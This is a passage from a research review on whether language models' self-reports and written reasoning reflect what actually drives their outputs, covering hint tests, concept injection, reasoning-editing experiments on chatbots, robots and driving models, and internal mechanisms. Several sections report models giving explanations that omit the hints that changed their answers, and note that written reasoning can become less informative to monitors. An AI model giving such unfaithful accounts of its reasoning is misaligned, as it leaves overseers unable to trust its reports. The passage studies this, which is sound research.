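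DeTure compares these models to an employee trained to deny having opinions about the work. We wouldn't conclude that the employee has none, and we would trust the employee's other statements less. But we know the employee has opinions because people generally do, and we have no such independent knowledge about a language model. If training makes a model deny having preferences or experience whatever its internal states are, the denial carries no information about those states and is not evidence either way.

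DeTure also worries that training a model to deny its states could make its other self-reports less accurate. Researchers could test this by taking models that report their decision weights fairly well, training some of them to deny having preferences, and giving the others an equal amount of unrelated training. If the first group's reports became less accurate while its choices stayed the same, the denial training would have damaged reports that researchers can check.

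## Stated reasoning compared with the process behind the answer

An explanation of a single answer, unlike a report about a lasting preference, is a claim about what caused that answer. People often make such claims, and psychologists were testing them long before language models existed.

### Reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

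In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process behind it. Their explanations are right when the real cause is a plausible one. The best evidence comes from an experiment with a sad passage from a novel. Removing a description of a messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted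 nearly the same effects. The readers' reports therefore contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed. Binder and colleagues also use a comparison with an outsider to judge whether a language model has privileged access.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their experiments don't show that people are never right. Their own predictions, however, turned out no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

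Their method also suits machines. An experimenter can change a possible cause, measure its effect and compare that effect with the machine's explanation. Their account of where wrong explanations come from is also plausible for language models, which learn from a vast amount of text in which people give reasons. But the human results are not evidence about what a network can access. Timing is another important difference, because a shopper's explanation comes after the choice and can't have caused it. A language model often writes its reasoning before its answer, and that text may help produce the answer.

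### The hint test

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of the people given this hint reported it, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

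Researchers now test language models in a similar way. They ask a question, then ask it again in a separate conversation with a cue added, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the note. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models gave reasons for biased answers without mentioning what had biased them.

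In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them, and acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) puts the rate of acknowledgement at less than 20%.

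Newer studies examine the reasoning and the visible answer separately. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a keyword search found hints acknowledged in 87.5% of open models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports even larger gaps for three models. The table shows the percentage of texts in which the model acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Reasoning | Visible answer |
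| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

These models' answers almost never mention the hint. The high figures for reasoning don't contradict Anthropic's low ones, because a text can mention a hint without saying that it changed the answer. Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method rated 69.7% of explanations as faithful and another 82.6%, and they disagreed most about hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

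Chance affects the rates too. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 of 100 questions, and on 4 of 100 when researchers ask again without a hint. The hint caused only about 16 of the 20 switches. If eight explanations mention it, the rate is closer to 8 in 16 than 8 in 20. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar correction and found that, for some words, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the cue had probably affected.

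A useless hint like Maier's would be a valuable addition to these tests. A model that mentions a hint may only be naming something conspicuous in its instructions. If it credited hints that hadn't changed its answer as often as hints that had, its mentions of the effective ones would be poor evidence that it can access its own reasons.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can also trace the causes inside a network instead of planting one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

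When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it output the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. This method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic could not have shown that the model had used a different process. The explanation is partly right, because the last digit does depend on the 6 and the 9. But it appears to be a confabulation, a plausible report that doesn't come from access to the process it describes. A model could produce this explanation solely from human writing about addition, which often mentions carrying the one.

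Other models seem to add in unfamiliar ways too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. A helix suits addition because its height can track a number's size while its angle repeats, as last digits do.

### Working memory and later justification

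Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer may help produce it, because each word a model writes becomes input for the next. The text can hold intermediate results that the model needs. It can also justify an answer that the network has already settled on. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research that used probes and found that models settled on an answer early and then continued to write out reasoning.

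A model is more likely to use written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks, because its network has a fixed number of layers to process each word. It may be able to add two small numbers in one pass through those layers, but a problem with twenty dependent steps can require more computation than one pass allows. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model can't solve a task without written reasoning, the necessary calculations have to appear in the text.

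Deleting part of a model's reasoning tests whether the model needs that part to reach its answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues introduced two versions of this test, one that makes the model answer early and one that removes steps. If a model gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, it probably didn't need the other eight. Jia and Mu test whether the model follows a wrong step. If the model has written "3 × 4 = 12", they might change this to "3 × 4 = 17", delete everything after it and make the model continue. The model can carry the error through to a wrong answer, point out the mistake, or continue as though the step still said 12.

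They tested Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on questions that it had originally answered correctly. The table shows percentages.

| Task | Accuracy on the whole task | Ignored the error | Pointed it out | Carried it through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

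The harder the task was for Gemma, the more often its answer followed the altered step. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school maths problems but inserted false statements in the others. They therefore also changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, where Gemma carried 64.5% of the errors through to its answer. When they inserted false statements instead, the rate was 6.5% in school maths and 18.6% in the same hard arithmetic problems. Difficulty raised the rate for both kinds of error, but by very different amounts.

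The figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and judged that 24% of the hard-reasoning cases carried the error through, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same. The split between ignoring an error and pointing it out is much less reliable, because it changes greatly with the wording of the labelling model's instructions.

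DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, carried through only 16.8% of errors even in hard reasoning. This doesn't show that the model ignores its written reasoning, since a model that points out a wrong step must have used the text to find it.

These tests also can't show whether the reasoning describes what happened inside the network. A teacher who adds two numbers in her head while writing the steps on a board may describe her method accurately, even though altering the board wouldn't change her answer. Conversely, a model's answer can depend on every step it writes, even if those steps leave out the hint that led to them.

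Another way to look for after-the-fact justification is to compare explanations for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when the models it tested reached opposite answers to the same question, all except GPT-4o gave highly similar step-by-step reasoning and changed only the final attribution. We would expect this if the steps had little effect on the answer, but two sound arguments can also share almost every sentence and differ only in the one that determines the conclusion.

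All this affects developers who monitor written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less informative to monitors.

### Robots that write a plan

Some robot controllers write a plan before each movement, so researchers can change the plan and measure what the arm does. Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced this design in 2024. When they rewrote the controller's plans using human feedback, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%, according to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026). *Fast ECoT* (2025) applied the early-answering test to similar controllers, forcing a movement after only some of the written steps and measuring how far it differed from the one after the full plan.

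Trinh and colleagues studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new plan every ten time steps. They replaced object names in the instruction, the plan or both, so that "Turn the knob on the stove" might become "Turn the knob on the cream cheese". In one attempt with a correct instruction and an altered plan, the robot picked up the cream cheese. The table shows results for ten simulated tasks.

| Instruction | Plan | Success (%) |
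| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The controller's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5 |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong objects | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

A correct plan improved success on all ten tasks when the instruction was wrong, so the movements depend on what the plan contains. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but it was 38 points below. They didn't test the wrong instruction with an empty plan, so some of the improvement may come from removing a misleading plan.

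Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, altered the same controller's plans on other tasks and found almost no effect on success. Over 100 attempts with correct instructions, the controller succeeded 86% of the time with its own plans, 89% with accurate ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no plan at all. Reversing the planned actions, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The changes did alter many gripper commands, but not in the direction the text specified.

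The controller often failed to follow even its own plans. When a plan called for grasping or releasing something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Some of the missing movements may only have been delayed, since a plan to pick up a bowl can precede the grasp by more than ten time steps, but delay is a less convincing explanation for the opposite movements.

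The two studies are easier to reconcile if plans, like instructions, matter mainly when the scene doesn't settle the task. Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks all take place in the same scene, so only words can tell the robot which one to do. In their earlier runs on three other groups of tasks, wrong names in the plan lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. Karnik and colleagues' test could have missed drops that small, since it could have missed effects of up to about 10 points. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which used plans made of numbers instead of words, similarly concluded that an explicit plan helped most when it carried information that the robot's observations didn't already provide.

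Controllers also differ in how much they need a plan. Trinh and colleagues report in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) that emptying the plan makes the small controller succeed less often, but DeepThinkVLA did as well without a plan in Karnik and colleagues' test.

Written reasoning seems to matter more in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, it wrote that it should accelerate through a green light, although the arrow for its own turn was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this text with reasoning that called for a stop, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They then used a separate network to steer the model's reasoning as it wrote, and the share that an AI judge considered correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The steering changed only the text, so the text must have affected the driving.

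In contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a case in which contradictory reasoning did not change the same model's path. That test used a single scene, and a model's reasoning can affect its path in some scenes but not others.

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had people evaluate a driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths. They then trained a model to write reasoning that matched the scene and was coherent from step to step, and it responded better to rare situations. But reasoning can have both qualities without affecting the car's path.

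Reasoning and movement can change together without one causing the other. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes removing an important object from the camera image and checking whether the reasoning and the path both change. If a pedestrian disappears, the model may stop writing about braking and also stop braking, but the image could have caused each change separately. The paper therefore also describes editing the reasoning directly and checking whether the path changes to match its new meaning.

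## Checking self-reports against planted or traced states

Editing a driving model's written reasoning can show whether the text affects the car's path. To check whether the text describes the network's internal state, researchers need an independent record of that state. They can plant a state by adding chosen numbers to the activations or by training a preference into the model, or they can trace an existing state with methods such as patching. They can then compare the planted or traced state with what the model outputs about itself.

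### What counts as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own internal state as introspective. The first two are that the description is accurate and that it is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would have changed if the state had. If a transformer model outputs "I am a transformer" only because of its training, the description is accurate but not grounded.

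The influence must also be internal, so it can't pass through the model's earlier output, as it does when a model infers from its own answers that it is weak at chess.

The last condition is that the network represents the state as its own before describing it. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations so that it is likely to output "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may start with "I am thinking about" and end with "love" because that is now the likeliest word. This answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model can give it without first representing itself as thinking about love. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects anything unusual, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely.

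### Injecting a concept

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about poetry" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average, which leaves a list of numbers *v* for poetry.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials.
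3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. Meanwhile, change the activations at that layer from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
4. Repeat the conversation without changing the activations.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. Another Claude model judged the answers.

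Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 concepts, at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, though that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Because the model misses most injections, a denial is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model misses 80% of those injections, 44% of the trials where it reports nothing contain one.

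Injection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes output the injected word before reporting the injection. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

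Claude Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. Among the other Claude models, more capable ones weren't consistently better. Models not yet trained as assistants often gave false alarms, and each did so at least as often as it named an injected concept. Some versions trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms. Later training therefore seems to matter a great deal, though it could affect the ability itself or only how readily a model answers such questions.

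Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model might have reported an injection only because doing so let it mention the concept, but when Lindsey allowed it to talk about any concept after answering "no", the success rate was still 18%. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

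In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" to a question where that made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he had also added the "bread" vector to its activations for an earlier sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the vector after the forced answer had no such effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, and altering them can make it falsely report that it meant the word. The effect was strongest at a layer only slightly past halfway through the model, so different mechanisms probably produce the reports in the two experiments.

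### Altered activations or odd text

Singh and colleagues found that scores on the sentence-sorting task fell to near chance once the text's meaning no longer revealed the answers. In another version, the labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied, and a probe given only the network's initial codes for the words predicted them at least as well as the model did. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection.

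They object that a model in a concept injection test may detect that something is odd without detecting that its activations have changed. To test this, they added trials that left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" a certain concept. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each of three open models answered that a thought had been injected, when the only other option was that nothing had been.

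| Model | No change | Altered activations | Altered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Like Claude, Gemma never reported an injection on unaltered trials, but it reported one far more often after odd text than after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern more clearly, but they also reported injections after odd text.

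The researchers then added altered text as a third possible answer. With one wording of the question, when Llama 3.1 70B's activations had been altered, it reported this correctly in 40.2% of trials and reported altered text in 37.6%. When the text was odd instead, it reported altered activations in 17.3% of trials and altered text in 27.7%. So when it reported any interference, it chose altered activations 52% of the time if they had been altered and 38% of the time if the text was odd. That difference is small, given how much the results varied between concepts.

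This weakens the case for introspection in these open models, but it doesn't settle whether Claude can introspect, because outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations. The injections also differed. Singh and colleagues tried many layers and used the one where each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. A change that early may be hard to tell apart from a change in the words themselves. In a separate test, Lindsey found that Claude models could often name an injected concept and also copy out the sentence they were reading, so they don't simply confuse the two. But Lindsey didn't ask them in that test where the concept came from.

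Lindsey's claim that some reports are accurate, grounded and internal still holds. Singh and colleagues accept that the reports depend on something beyond the input, but they dispute whether the reports meet the fourth condition, that the model represents the state as its own. They imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be reliable without representing anything as its own state. It could even explain a complete success, in which the model also names the injected concept, because once the rule had produced "yes", the injected vector could supply the word "poetry". Lindsey says he didn't demonstrate the fourth condition directly, so the word "awareness" in his title goes further than his evidence.

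Training can make models much more reliable at detecting injections. Singh and colleagues cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained a version of Qwen2.5 32B that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But such training may give a model a new, narrow ability to detect injections rather than reveal one it already had.

### Separate parts for whether and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. Their prompt listed ten words with labels, and they added a concept vector to the activations for one word or for none. The model had to output the label of the altered word, or "none" if no word was altered. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own output. The table gives percentages averaged over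 six kinds of label. Guessing among the ten positions would score 10% in the first column.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

The averages hide some very poor results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" to only 13% of unaltered prompts.

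The researchers then patched attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, they found a set of 32 heads in the middle layers that affects whether the model reports any position. Copying these "gate heads" from an injected run into an unaltered one made the model report positions more often, and copying them in the other direction suppressed such reports. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position the model reports.

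To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' activity from an injection at one position with the router heads' activity from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Supplying the router heads with a position didn't fully restore the reports if the gate heads' activity came from an unaltered run.

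Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, to test whether any large disturbance would make the models report a position. The models did so no more often than on unaltered prompts, which counts against a mechanism that responds only to size. The comparison favours the concepts, though, because the researchers had chosen the 300 that the models located best from a large vocabulary, but hadn't selected the random directions this way. They also compared these concepts with ones the models located poorly. The well-located concepts changed the gate heads' input by only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much, but the heads were 1.2 to 1.8 times as responsive to them.

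The study gives better evidence of how these reports arise than of whether they are introspective. Zou and colleagues argue that the gate is evidence against the model translating the injected state directly into an answer, and so indirectly supports the fourth condition. But a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether the bell rings and another that lights up a room number, without representing its own state. The injections were also extreme. They were three to six times the size of the original activations, and went into the first layer of Llama and Gemma and the fourth of Qwen, where the activations are still close to the input words.

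### Choosing and reporting with the same parts

A learned preference is a less artificial state. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with invented characters, this time on open models so that they could examine the networks as well as the reports. They trained Qwen3 32B on the characters' choices but never on reports, adjusting only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network.

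After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended decision weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of how they chose.

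Where the learned preferences sit in the network seems to affect how accurately a model reports them. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version of the model lost its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the version from step 1,000. In the 14-billion-weight model, which normally reported badly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

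They next asked whether one could recognize accurate reporters without reading their reports. For each new character, they trained another small adapter on each of the two versions of the 32B model. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, where 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions.

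The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The adapter contributed most at layer 38 for both tasks in accurate reporters, but at layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing in inaccurate ones. To check these estimates, the researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

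Plunkett and colleagues' experiment left open the possibility that training might have taught the models a habit and a separate description of it. These results help address that problem. If the same stored preference affects both the choices and the report, the report is grounded in that preference. But all the accurate reporters were built on one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on another, so the 32 pairs compare only two versions. Any other difference between those versions could also have affected the similarity. The scores overlap too much to classify a single model with confidence, and Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a confabulator that happens to be right.

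### Training models to explain their own parts

Researchers can also use states they have already traced to teach a model to describe itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- How would the output change if activations from another run replaced some of the model's own?
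- How would the answer change without part of the input, such as a hint?

Existing methods supplied the correct answers. For questions about features, the researchers inserted the feature's pattern into the explaining model in place of a word and trained the model to output a label, such as "city names". They compared Llama 3.1 8B with other explainers. The first score in the table is a judge's rating of how well new labels matched the existing ones. For the second score, the explainers received whole sets of activations instead of single features. It measures how well their explanations predicted activity, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

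| Explainer | Match with existing labels | Whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped Llama 3.1 8B explain its own features. It needed only 0.8% as much training data to match the results of borrowing the most similar feature's label. It also did better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, and they report the same pattern for the questions about replaced activations and missing input.

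But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, explained Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. A model with a near-identical activation format therefore has the same advantage. Much of the 70B model's disadvantage also disappeared once the researchers fitted a translation between the two formats. These results fit Song and colleagues' finding that similarity between models can look like privileged access. Singh and colleagues similarly attribute the advantage to a model's design, since every network works in its own format.

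The explainer also receives the feature as an input, so it doesn't have to find it in its own ongoing activity. Similarly, a person may read their own handwriting better than a stranger can without remembering what they were thinking when they wrote it. Such explanations could still be very useful. If a model accurately predicted whether its answer would change without a hint, it would provide information that its written reasoning often leaves out.

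### States that a model can put into words

Models may be able to report some of their internal states and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the reportable ones with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a very small change to the activations at layer *ℓ* would affect the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones:

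*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>, for *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t′* the position of its effect. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a set of activations by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out a general tendency to mention something, rather than an effect that occurs in only one context.

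When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists of words active in the network included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. Only a few such words are strongly active at once, and most of the network's features lie outside this set. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out.

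Gurnee and colleagues compare this set to a global workspace, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who work outside Anthropic, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions helped shape the study before it was published.

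The lens mainly covers concepts that the model can express in one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. A word on the list is also not a self-report. "Halfway" may be likely to affect the model's output even if the model can't correctly answer, when asked, that it was tracking its progress.

Still, if most of a model's processing lies outside this set, its accurate reports about some states are poor evidence that it can report the others. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 may have been inaccurate because the calculations it used are among the states it can't put into words.

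### From planted states to ordinary ones

Lindsey, like Zou and colleagues, took his concept vectors from moments when the model was about to talk about the concept, so the planted states are probably among the easiest to put into words. Success in reporting them is weak evidence that a model can report a calculation or bias that never comes close to being expressed. The explanation at the start of the experiment also made detection easier, because it warned the model that someone may have altered its network. Models don't get that warning in ordinary conversations.

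Ordinary states may also be much rarer than injected states are in experiments, so false alarms matter more. Suppose a state occurs in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and a model reports it 20% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it isn't. The model will produce 20 correct reports and 99 false ones, so only about one report in six will be right. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

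The experiments on learned preferences are a better guide to ordinary states, because the model uses those preferences in its choices and nobody injects anything while it reports them. But they concern simple preferences with five numbers each, and the version of the model from step 1,000 chose well while reporting its preferences poorly. Researchers also needed the choices to tell which version's reports to trust, so these reports don't yet rival the monitors in the way Dennett expected Cog's reports to.

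A stronger test would alter one of these preferences inside the network without retraining it. If researchers changed Macbeth's stored weight for ceiling height from 20 to 45, his choices and the model's report of that weight should both shift to match, while its reports about his other preferences should stay the same. Researchers could then repeat the test on preferences that a model acquired in its original training, which nobody chose in advance.
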